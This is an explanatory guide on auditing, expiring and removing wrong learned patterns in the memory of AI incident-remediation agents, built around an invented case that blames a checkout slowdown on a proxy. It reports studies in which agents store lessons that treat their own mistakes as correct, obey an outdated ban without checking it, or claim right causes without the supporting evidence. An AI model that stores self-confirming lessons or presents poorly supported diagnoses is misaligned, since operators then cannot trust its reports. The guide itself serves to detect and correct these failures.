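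Some of the correlation in the first column is automatic, because the researchers measured both sets of errors against the same truth. The last column is therefore more reliable, and outside evidence does much better on it. But these were factual questions, and reference sources often contain the answers to those. No document records what slowed the checkout service that day, so an auditor has to reconstruct the cause from telemetry.

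Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards the other. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and even an unlimited panel couldn't exceed 2.6. The nine models were right in 90.9 percent of their unanimous verdicts, compared with 99.99 percent for independent judges of similar accuracy. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' errors may be differences of interpretation.

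Model judges could still screen out entries that name no mechanism. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), they largely agreed with 12 people about whether 24 explanations of software failures met criteria for describing causes and suggesting useful action. However, an entry that explains a cause well may still have the wrong cause.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) recommends checking a result with different code from the code that produced it. Asadolahi and colleagues applied the idea to their database agent with a method called LUCID. It marks a stored query as doubtful if the query crashes, times out, gives different results when repeated, or returns nothing when the question should have an answer. It also marks a query that filters on a name that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the name from another record.

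Ninety percent of the records LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with about 46 percent of all records. LUCID is the method behind the earlier result of 56.9 percent accuracy, compared with 54.0 percent with self-grading and 52.4 percent without memory. Its lead over self-grading was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other.

An auditor could easily run similar checks on incident records. If a diagnosis names a server that appears nowhere in that incident's telemetry, the agent may have taken the name from an older entry. These checks miss many errors, including the one in the proxy entry, whose query results are genuine.

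### Having several models review each lesson

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had more success with model reviewers in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, first published in June 2026 as *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap*. An agent falls into the self-confirmation trap when it makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that treats the mistake as correct. For example, an agent tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent stores advice to reorder the steps and try again.

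The method has three stages, called execute, distil and verify. Two different models each attempt a task twice without access to each other's work. A third model checks the four attempts against the rules and the tools' responses, then proposes one to three lessons and specifies when each applies. The first two models vote separately on each lesson, and the memory stores only those that both approve.

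People who didn't know which method had produced each lesson then looked for the trap in lessons from retail customer-service tasks. They found it in 22 percent of lessons from an agent reflecting on its own single attempt, 16 percent of those from ReasoningBank, 11 percent of those from a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts by one model, and 5 percent of those from the new method.

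Average task success across three customer-service domains also improved, from 76.4 percent without memory to 82.3 percent with the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank and 86.6 percent with the new method. The vote contributed a small part of the gain. On the retail tasks, success rose from 82.2 percent without memory to 87.1 percent with the first two stages and 88.6 percent with all three.

Of every 100 lessons the third model proposed, 80 were correct. The vote kept about 66 of those and only 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so it excluded 18 wrong lessons from the agent's memory but also about 14 correct ones.

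One reviewer alone would have let through 40 percent of the wrong lessons, and the other 32 percent. If their mistakes were independent, about 13 percent would have got past both, and 12 percent did. The two models therefore showed no sign of tending to make the same mistakes, unlike the graders that Asadolahi and colleagues tested. This is most likely because the reviewers could check each lesson against written rules and the tools' responses. Zhu, Qi and colleagues don't report how many lessons they examined, so the close match could partly be luck.

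An auditor of a remediation agent would have many tool responses but no authoritative reference for what caused each fault. The reviewers also never reran a task to test a lesson, and they might have repeated misconceptions from their own attempts. Two models could easily agree on the wrong cause for the proxy entry if both saw only the full connection pool.

### Right words and right answers can mislead

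An auditor with thousands of entries to check may want to compare them automatically with engineers' reports. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) show why this is risky. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and asked models to predict each root cause from a description of the symptoms.

The researchers checked 375 predictions from three models by hand and found that only 26.4 percent named the right cause. On the full set of incidents, the same models' top predictions averaged between 79 and 82 out of 100 on a common measure of similarity in meaning.

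In one incident, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, stopped customers from attaching files to support requests. The model's diagnosis was a fault in the "backend service, API, or database", but it still scored well. Tran and colleagues explain that reports often take the form "A due to B", where A is the visible failure and B is the cause. A model can therefore score well by copying A from the description, even if it gets B wrong.

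The checkout entry has the same form. "Checkout slowed because every database connection was in use due to a defective proxy" shares 12 of its 14 words with the same sentence ending in "a report job", but the two name different causes. An auditor should therefore compare only the cause, and remember that the engineers' reports may be incomplete or wrong.

Even an entry with the right cause may rest on too little evidence. In Cloud-OpsBench, Wang, Yu and colleagues listed the facts an agent would need to establish for each of 754 recorded faults, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1 percent of cases in the smaller application and 29.4 percent in the larger one. These made up nearly half of its correct diagnoses.

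In one case, no traffic reached a shipping service because Kubernetes was set to send it to programs labelled "shipping_service", but the programs were labelled "shippingservice". An agent correctly reported that the labels didn't match without ever looking at the programs. In another case, an agent correctly blamed a slow product catalogue service on a deliberate delay in the service's code, a three-second pause, without opening the code.

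The researchers examined 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message or event without tracing its source, and in 22 it guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. In the other 5, it proved the cause by a route the researchers hadn't listed.

A lucky guess does no harm in the incident where it is right, but it can teach the agent to skip a check. The next time a service slows down in the same way, the code may contain no pause. An audit should therefore record separately whether the agent identified the right cause and whether the evidence established it.

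An agent can also collect all the required evidence and still name the wrong cause, as the small model Qwen3-14B did in 21.7 percent of cases in the smaller application. A complete list of queries therefore doesn't show that the agent interpreted the results correctly.

### Re-examining an entry and recording the verdict

Before opening the record, the auditor should write down what evidence would establish the cause. For the proxy entry, this could be that every connection was taken, many of them were idle, and the database was running no unusually heavy queries. The agent's record contains only the first of these facts.

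The best reviewer is an engineer who knows the service and hasn't seen the agent's explanation. The engineer writes a diagnosis from the saved telemetry, then compares it with the entry. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) took similar precautions in a small study of vehicle software, where experts rated unlabelled hypotheses under a plan fixed in advance. One of its two model judges had also generated the hypotheses, so the study reported the models' ratings separately.

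The evidence attached to an entry isn't always enough to judge whether the entry is sound. *Memory Is a Derivation* points out that an agent may leave out evidence that supports a sound memory, and that true statements can combine into a claim that none of them supports. The pool was full and service recovered after a restart, but neither fact shows that the proxy was defective. The auditor should therefore search the wider telemetry and test both the individual facts and the link between them.

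The verdict should be "supported", "contradicted" or "unresolved", with a date, the reviewer's name and the deciding evidence. If the query log from the incident shows the report job's heavy queries, the proxy entry is contradicted. If the log has expired, the entry is unresolved. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) recommends using an unresolved status, recording why a memory was excluded and providing a way to restore it, because strict filtering can also remove memories the agent needs.

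An unresolved entry still needs a decision about how far the agent should trust it. Asadolahi and colleagues show that marking an entry down is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong exceeds:

h / (g + h)

where g is the gain from marking down a wrong entry and h is the loss from marking down a correct one. Suppose that doubting a wrong proxy entry saves 20 minutes per incident, while doubting a correct one costs 5 minutes of extra checks. The threshold is then 5/25, or 20 percent. The earlier calculation gave the defective proxy a 39 percent chance of being real, so the entry is more likely wrong than right and the agent should treat it as doubtful.

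When the audit finds the right cause, the auditor should add it to the memory. Zhu, Qi and colleagues selected retail tasks in which the agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong, and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions. The agent repeated the mistake in 50 percent of runs with the wrong lesson, 30 percent with the lesson removed and 20 percent with a corrected one. Task success was 40, 55 and 65 percent, respectively.

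New patterns should come early in the queue, since a correction has more effect before similar records accumulate.

### Warning signs and the log an auditor needs

Some signs of an entrenched pattern are visible without re-examining any incident. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to audit the pattern sooner but doesn't prove the pattern wrong.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
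|---|---|
| The incident keeps returning after a fix that the memory calls proven | The fix is a known mitigation, and the permanent repair is waiting |
| Investigations of one symptom grow shorter and query fewer systems | The agent has learned which checks matter |
| The agent almost never tests another cause | Other causes are rare, and someone has measured how rare |
| Most supporting records are descendants of one early entry | The first diagnosis was right |
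| Confidence rises although every new record contains the same kind of evidence | That evidence really does distinguish the causes |
| Engineers often overrule the diagnosis, but the entry doesn't change | They disagree about the action, and the cause is right |
| Memory-off comparisons differ mostly in one direction | The memory corrects a weakness in the model |

The checkout pattern would show at least the first and third signs.

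An auditor can look for most of these signs only if the system kept the right records. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that every memory system it reviewed could write and retrieve entries, but none fully supported handling conflicts between entries or checking them against evidence. Operators will probably have to log some of the following themselves.

| Log field | What the auditor can learn |
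|---|---|
| Entry's identifier, version, author, model and writing instruction | Which other entries could have the same fault |
| Source incidents, with the exact queries, times and results | Whether the events happened and support the cause |
| Earlier entries in view when the agent wrote this one | Which records are descendants, and which are independent |
| Every retrieval, including files loaded automatically | How often the agent uses the entry |
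| Checks that the agent ran, moved or skipped after reading it | How the entry changed the investigation |
| First diagnosis, final diagnosis, action and outcome, each with a time | Whether recovery followed a diagnosis that later changed |
| Who confirmed or rejected the cause, and by what test | Whether anything stronger than a recovery supports it |
| Past audit verdicts and their reasons | Whether a rejected claim has returned |

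The source incidents matter most for lessons. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a summary can merge many episodes with known sources into one claim without a source, and then nobody can trace an action to its origin or undo it. The fifth field is probably the one operators most often lack. *Closing the Feedback Loop* argues that a system must assess both whether the task succeeded and how stored knowledge affected the agent's reasoning.

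The agent should save the query results that determined each diagnosis, not just links to the telemetry, because many systems delete logs after a few weeks. These results take up far less space than the full logs.

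## Expiring learned patterns and removing what they produced

An audit verdict of "supported" describes the system as it was on the day of the audit. Suppose an auditor confirms that when payment errors follow a release, rolling back to version 4 stops them. A month later, engineers change the database in a way that version 4 can't read. The agent learned the pattern correctly, but following it is now dangerous. The proxy entry, by contrast, was wrong from the start, because the proxy never slowed the checkout service.

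Expiry rules are designed for patterns that have become outdated, and they help much less with patterns that were never true.

Stale advice has already contributed to at least one large outage. In March 2026, after press reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon stated that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference had been removed before the meeting. Amazon disputes the Financial Times account, says that no incident involved AI-written code, and blames systems that let a user error spread too far. It doesn't say whether the tool had its own memory, so the case shows only that an AI's inferences from outdated text can affect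 production, even when a person decides whether to follow them.

### How fast a true pattern goes stale

If changes that invalidate a pattern arrive at random, once every 90 days on average, the chance that the pattern still holds after t days is:

e^(−t/90)

This gives 72 percent after 30 days, 37 percent after 90 and 14 percent after 180. Suppose a fifth of the agent's entries were wrong from the start.

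| Age of entry | Still right | Was right, now stale | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 74% | 6% | 20% |
| 30 days | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| 90 days | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 180 days | 11% | 69% | 20% |

Of the week-old entries that were wrong, about three quarters had been wrong from the start. An age limit short enough to remove them would also delete nearly everything else the agent had learned.

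The right limit also depends on what the pattern describes. A 90-day-old pattern is almost certainly stale if it describes a service that changes in relevant ways every 10 days, but it still has an 88 percent chance of holding if it describes a network layout that changes every two years.

A fixed age limit does the most harm to patterns for rare failures. Suppose the payment gateway's security certificate expires once a year, and the agent has learned to recognise the resulting errors and where to install the new certificate. A 90-day limit would delete that pattern about nine months before the next expiry. It makes more sense to keep old patterns but lower the agent's trust in them.

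*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this forgetting and distinguishes it from deleting. One system it covers, Kumiho, never alters a stored version. A separate tag marks the active version, and searches skip retired versions unless asked to include them. An agent facing an expired certificate could still find last year's entry, labelled as old.

In the audit example, the agent should run a quick check before relying on an entry once the chance that the entry is wrong exceeds 20 percent. At a rate of one invalidating change every 90 days, even an entry that was certainly right at first reaches that point after 20 days.

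### Expiry after a change or a period of disuse

Age is only an indirect sign that a pattern's conditions have changed, so a better rule tracks those conditions directly. The agent stores each pattern with the things it depends on, such as a software version, a setting or a schedule. When one of them changes, the memory suspends the pattern until it passes a new test. This rule would have suspended the rollback pattern on the day engineers changed the database.

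The list of dependencies has to be narrow. A service with 20 releases a week has about 257 in 90 days. If only one of those invalidates the pattern, re-testing after every release means about 256 unnecessary tests.

Any mistake about the cause also carries over into the list. The proxy entry would name the proxy's version and pool size. If engineers moved the report job to a separate copy of the database, the slowdowns would stop, but nothing on the list would have changed. The entry would stay active and could mislead the agent about the next slowdown, whatever caused it.

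Removing entries that the agent seldom uses takes little effort, and in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues it greatly shrank the agents' memories with little loss. It is riskier when those entries are the only ones of their kind. Researchers encountered this problem decades ago in case-based reasoning, where a program solves a problem by adapting the solution to a similar past case.

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, used a program that valued houses. Its 50 starting cases were enough to solve all 160 test problems. The program then added each problem it solved, but it could hold only 75 cases, so it soon had to delete one for every one it added. One deletion rule scored each case by usefulness:

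how often the program uses it × average saving − cost of searching through it

Under this rule, the program could solve only 80 percent of the problems it could solve before. Deleting cases at random left it able to solve 86 percent.

Under Smyth and Keane's own rule, the program first works out which cases can replace one another. A case is pivotal if no other stored case could solve its problem. The program deletes replaceable cases first and pivotal ones last, and it lost no problem-solving ability this way. Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal, and 27 would have been enough to solve all the problems.

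The usefulness score would rank the two checkout-shop patterns in the wrong order, so an operator short of space would delete the correct one, the certificate pattern, first. If that pattern saves three hours once a year, it scores 15 minutes a month. If the proxy restart seems to save 10 minutes every week, it scores about 43 minutes a month.

Two differences limit the comparison. Smyth and Keane's program couldn't solve anything without a suitable case, whereas a remediation agent can investigate from scratch, so a deletion usually slows its diagnosis rather than preventing it. Their rule also depends on the stored cases being right. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* later showed that the rule is sensitive to noisy cases. A wrong diagnosis that resembles nothing else in the memory would look pivotal, so the rule would probably leave it until last.

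### Expiry after a failed re-test

Of these rules, only re-testing checks whether the pattern is true. The test has to be one that a wrong pattern would probably fail. To test whether a defective proxy is the cause, the agent could check whether many connections are idle while the pool is full. Suppose this happens in 90 percent of slowdowns caused by a defective proxy and 10 percent of other slowdowns. One positive result would raise the agent's belief that the proxy is at fault from 39 to 85 percent, and one negative result would lower it to 7 percent.

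The agent can run this test only during a slowdown. For the yearly certificate, engineers could rehearse the failure by installing an expired certificate on a test server.

| Rule | Rollback to version 4 (stale) | Proxy restart (never true, used weekly) | Expired certificate (true, used yearly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day age limit | Stays active until the limit | Deletes it, but the agent can learn it again | Deletes it wrongly |
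| Change in a listed dependency | Suspends it the same day | Misses it, because the list names the wrong component | Keeps it |
| 90 days without use | Keeps it if payment errors are common | Keeps it | Deletes it wrongly |
| Failed re-test | Suspends it at the next test | Suspends it if the test can separate the causes | Keeps it, but may need a rehearsal |

Tests take time, so an agent with thousands of entries can't repeat them all, and it may choose the wrong ones to repeat. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six inherited one-line memories about a business and let them read the source records for two memories of their choice before deciding what to do. One memory was a warning that a discount had lost customers and must not be used again. In some runs a newer record had withdrawn the ban, and any model that asked for that memory's source would see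 both the original record and the newer one.

In the main run, models checked the underlying records in 20 percent of episodes when their memory contained a ban, compared with 67 percent when the same memory had none. When the ban was out of date, they still obeyed it in 116 of 150 episodes. Models followed the newer record in all 32 episodes where they saw it, so the problem was what they chose to read. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to fetch that record, decisions that matched it rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models showed an effect in the same direction.

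Showing the agent how old each entry is may not be enough. Nakayashiki tested something similar by printing the date of the latest source record beside every memory. The dates didn't measurably move the models' checks to the right place, though the result was too imprecise to rule out a small benefit. A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on an action under consideration worked far better. With it, correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150.

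That instruction was tested under favourable conditions, since the outdated ban concerned the most tempting action. It might not help models find other kinds of stale entries. The models were also severely short of checks. With four checks instead of two, they checked the ban 89 percent of the time without any help.

A remediation agent's memory contains bans such as "never roll back the payment service" or "ruled out Kafka". They sound settled, and each one prevents the action that might show that it is out of date. The operator should therefore have a program schedule re-tests and put these bans near the front of the queue, because an agent left to choose may never re-test them.

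### Why success is a poor reason to renew a pattern

A tempting compromise is to restart an entry's clock whenever the agent uses it successfully. But suppose that service recovers after a proxy restart 60 percent of the time, whatever the cause, and that the agent restarts the proxy every week. After each success, the agent will use the entry 12 more times within 90 days. The entry expires only if all 12 restarts fail:

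0.4¹² ≈ 0.000017, or about 1 in 60,000

At that rate the entry would last about 1,900 years on average. The correct pattern for the yearly certificate would expire after its first 90 days.

The result changes if only the idle-connection test can renew an entry and two failed tests in a row suspend it. With the same 90 and 10 percent rates, a wrong pattern would last a little over two tests on average and a correct one about 110. These figures assume that test errors are independent. An agent that always misreads the same measurement would do worse.

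Komodor's *The Investigator That Remembers* describes how Klaudia, the company's AI SRE, stores and ranks what it learns. This is a vendor's account and gives no measurements. After each investigation, Klaudia saves a few specific facts, such as a dependency between two services or what did and didn't fix a problem. When it searches these facts, it first filters them by cluster and resource, then ranks those that remain mainly by relevance, adjusting for recency and for how often later incidents have confirmed them. Facts that keep proving useful gain weight, and the others sink in the ranking. Klaudia also records which facts shaped each answer.

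This should work well against stale patterns that the agent has stopped using, which is the danger Komodor discusses. The weekly restart is harder to expire. Komodor publishes no decay rate, but suppose that a fact's weight halves every 30 days and that each success adds 1. The restart's weight would settle at about 6, while a new entry that correctly identifies the report job as the cause would start at 1. Both match the same symptoms on the same service, so relevance can't separate them. The restart will tend to rank first because of its weight, which gives it the next chance to gain more.

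The certificate entry would have a weight of only 0.0002 by the time the agent needed it. Klaudia would probably still find it, because relevance counts for more and few other facts concern that certificate.

Klaudia reports memories in the past tense, as things somebody observed or did, rather than as advice, which could limit the damage. For example, "A restart preceded recovery on 3 March" is true regardless of what slowed checkout. But Komodor doesn't describe any step that re-tests whether a stored cause was right, so a confirmation may mean only that service recovered again.

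Little research exists on how fast trust should fade. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested four decay rates in an agent that chose among several ways of using its past records and learned from the results.

| Attempts until a result loses half its weight | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 35 | 90.0% | 48.7% |
| About 70 | 87.3% | 44.7% |
| About 350 | 96.0% | 54.0% |
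| Never | 88.7% | 48.7% |

Slow fading did best, but the fastest rate beat the next fastest, so the results don't show a clear trend. They also concern feedback about methods, not the expiry of lessons, so an operator can't use them to choose an expiry rate for incident patterns.

### How a deleted lesson comes back

The same paper is mainly about what happens after an agent follows a wrong lesson. The memory stores the agent's actions as episodes. When a model later writes new lessons from those episodes, it can infer the same error again, even if it never sees the original lesson. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. If the operator deletes only the original lesson, the stored episodes and any lessons already drawn from them remain.

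Suppose the operator deletes only the checkout advice, "exhausted database connections; restart the proxy". Thirty episodes remain, each with a full connection pool, a restart and a recovery. The next time the agent summarises its experience, it will very likely write the same advice.

Deleting a record can leave its contents in a summary built from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents an invented code, letting the memory build a summary, deleting the original record and then asking for the code. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the code correctly in about two thirds of cases, but never in matched runs where the memory had never contained it. The model's success after deletion is unsurprising, because the summary repeated the records word for word.

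In a second test, which is closer to the checkout problem, the complete code no longer appeared anywhere, but its three parts remained in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the code in 62 to 99 percent of cases. Deleting a conclusion doesn't help much if its parts and the rule for combining them both remain.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the episodes but no longer storing lessons. For each task, their agent writes guidance from relevant episodes, uses it once and discards it. The table compares this with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks.

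| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the discarding agent averaged 59.9 percent success. An agent that reused raw episodes averaged 53.5 percent, one that stored only lessons 49.0 percent, and one that stored both 49.3 percent. Having GPT-5.5 vet new lessons before storage raised a lesson-based memory's success on shopping tasks from 38.7 to 46.0 percent, but adding the vetted lessons to the discarding agent lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

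This is fairly good evidence that storing lessons can hurt, but the evidence that errors regenerate through episodes is much weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But if the tasks were hard, both lessons could be flagged without one inheriting an error from the other. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes for this comparison and had not checked the totals against the underlying logs. They present the result as an association, not proof of the mechanism.

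Another of their tests supplied deliberately wrong skills on 30 tasks. The success rate was 20 percent, compared with 23 percent without skills and 40 percent with correct ones. The test measured only the immediate effect, so it doesn't show whether the error would return after the wrong skills were deleted.

Discarding lessons wouldn't be enough for the checkout agent, because new guidance drawn from the same thirty episodes would still be to restart. Discarding them may also work less well in operations than in household chores, since written playbooks did better than raw histories in the Self-Defining Operator's tests. It is safer for an operator to assume that removing a pattern has to include correcting the episodes behind it.

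### Deciding which descendants to remove

When a record is corrected, most memory systems don't correct the entries derived from it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, invalidated source records in six existing systems and found that 70 to 94 percent of the affected entries were still in use afterwards. Their method first withdraws all the affected entries at once. It then builds replacements from evidence that is still valid, tests them, and puts into use only those that pass and whose own sources have also passed.

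This method left no affected entry in use because it withdraws them all, and the researchers gave it a complete record of which entry came from which. More entries could be restored when the source was corrected than when it was deleted. On a benchmark of tool use, 45 percent of the repairable entries came back after a correction and 22 percent after a deletion. On a benchmark of long tasks, the figures were 33 and 5 percent. A correction gives the rebuilding step something to work from, which is a good reason to find the true cause before starting a large removal.

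Withdrawing everything also makes sound entries unavailable. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how many. A simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored yes-or-no conclusions based on them. Each wrong fact was corrected 20 steps after it arrived. Leaving an outdated conclusion in memory lowered accuracy on later questions from 99.6 to 90.7 percent, so some removal was necessary. But only about a quarter of the conclusions based on a corrected fact were wrong.

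The rest survived because they had enough other support. If either of two facts is enough to support a conclusion and both seemed true, correcting one doesn't change the conclusion. Chae and colleagues call a set of facts that is enough to settle a conclusion a certificate. They had a model record only the entries that materially supported each conclusion. Following these links from a corrected fact reached only about half of the conclusions downstream of it at the greatest depth tested, but 95 to 100 percent of the wrong ones at every depth. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two thirds of the wrong ones.

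Recording only what supported a conclusion would be risky for diagnoses. That experiment used fixed logical rules to connect facts to conclusions, but the proxy entry can influence a diagnosis without supporting it, by making the agent skip the database. An operator should log every entry the agent had in view and mark the ones it relied on. If an entry later expires, the operator can then withdraw every diagnosis made with it in view, and first repair those that relied on it.

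Other support for a claim counts only if it is independent. *Stashbird* (2026) deletes an episode by removing it from the list of sources behind each claim. It then removes only the claims that have no sources left, and hides affected summaries from search until the system rewrites them. This is sensible for unrelated episodes. But if the original checkout episode were deleted this way, the proxy claim would remain because the 29 later episodes are also listed as sources. The agent wrote all 29 with the claim in view, so they shouldn't count.

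In practice, there is rarely a complete record of which entries were derived from which. If the memory saved 90 percent of the links, following them would reach only 73 percent of the entries three steps away along a single chain, and 59 percent of those five steps away. *Always-On Agents* adds that copies of a fact may sit in logs, embeddings, cached prompts, shared memories and stored skills. An operator therefore needs to search by content as well as follow the links.

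Some descendants of a belief are actions rather than text. When an agent retracts a belief, *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revokes other beliefs drawn from it and quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them. It marks reversible actions for reversal, which a person or another program must then carry out, and logs irreversible ones as harm already done. It also rejects new entries whose ancestors are awaiting removal, so the agent can't rewrite the claim during the clean-up.

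### Removing the checkout pattern

In the invented case, an auditor has checked the database log from one slowdown, found heavy queries from the report job, and marked the proxy entry "contradicted". The table lists what the entry has produced by then, including a runbook (written instructions for engineers).

| What the pattern produced | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| A summary line and a playbook step | Withdraw them, then rewrite them from re-examined episodes |
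| Thirty episodes | Keep the observations and replace the stated cause |
| A runbook page that recommends a restart | Correct it, look for copies and tell the engineers who use it |
| A script that restarts the proxy when the pool is full | Require a person's approval until a test shows whether it helps |
| A connection pool enlarged from 50 to 80 | Review it separately, since more connections may add load to a slow database |
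| Payments that a restart interrupted | List them for the payments team, because nobody can undo the interruption |

The removal then takes seven steps.

1. **Withdraw before repairing.** Hide the entry and every known descendant from the agent, including any file that loads automatically. Block new entries that cite them. Keep copies, because the investigation needs them.

2. **Find the rest.** Follow the recorded links, then search for "proxy", "connection pool" and "restart" in the memory, the runbooks, the scripts and the change history. Include changes that engineers made on the agent's advice, which may not mention the agent.

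3. **Re-examine the episodes without the old explanation.** Suppose that query logs survive for 18 of the thirty. An engineer, or an agent with its memory off, finds the report job in 15 of them. In the other 3, many connections were idle and the database was quiet, so the proxy probably was at fault. The remaining 12 become "unresolved", and nobody should assume that they follow the same proportions.

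4. **Settle the automated actions.** In the next slowdown, leave one copy of the proxy untreated for comparison. If the restart makes no difference, the script can go. If it helps, keep it as a mitigation with no claim about the cause. Reverse other changes one at a time, so that a new problem has an obvious source.

5. **Write the lessons again from the beginning.** The new version should say that the report job caused most of the slowdowns with surviving evidence and a proxy fault caused a few, and that listing the running queries separates them. Give the model all 18 episodes at once and keep the old lesson out of its view. Zhang and colleagues found that lessons written in one pass from household tasks beat lessons updated batch by batch by 17 to 38 percentage points.

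6. **Keep the verdict where the agent will find it.** An empty space in the memory invites the same inference. The record should give the date and the deciding evidence, and require an idle-connection check before any new entry blames the proxy. It shouldn't forbid the diagnosis, because 3 of the 18 episodes support it.

7. **Test for what remains.** Take a copy of the cleaned memory, leave out the new lesson, and have the agent diagnose past slowdowns with that copy and again with no memory. In the earlier trial, the agent blamed the proxy in 70 percent of investigations with the memory and 40 percent without it. If the cleaned copy still gives 60 percent over enough incidents, the claim probably survives somewhere, and the files that load automatically are the first place to look.

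That last test leaves out the new lesson because advice to check the report job could lower the figure even if the agent were still using an old copy of the proxy claim. Once the two rates agree, the operator can add the lesson and put the memory back into service. The report job still needs a fix. Until somebody moves it or makes its queries lighter, checkout will keep slowing down whenever the job runs, and each slowdown will give the agent another chance to blame the proxy.
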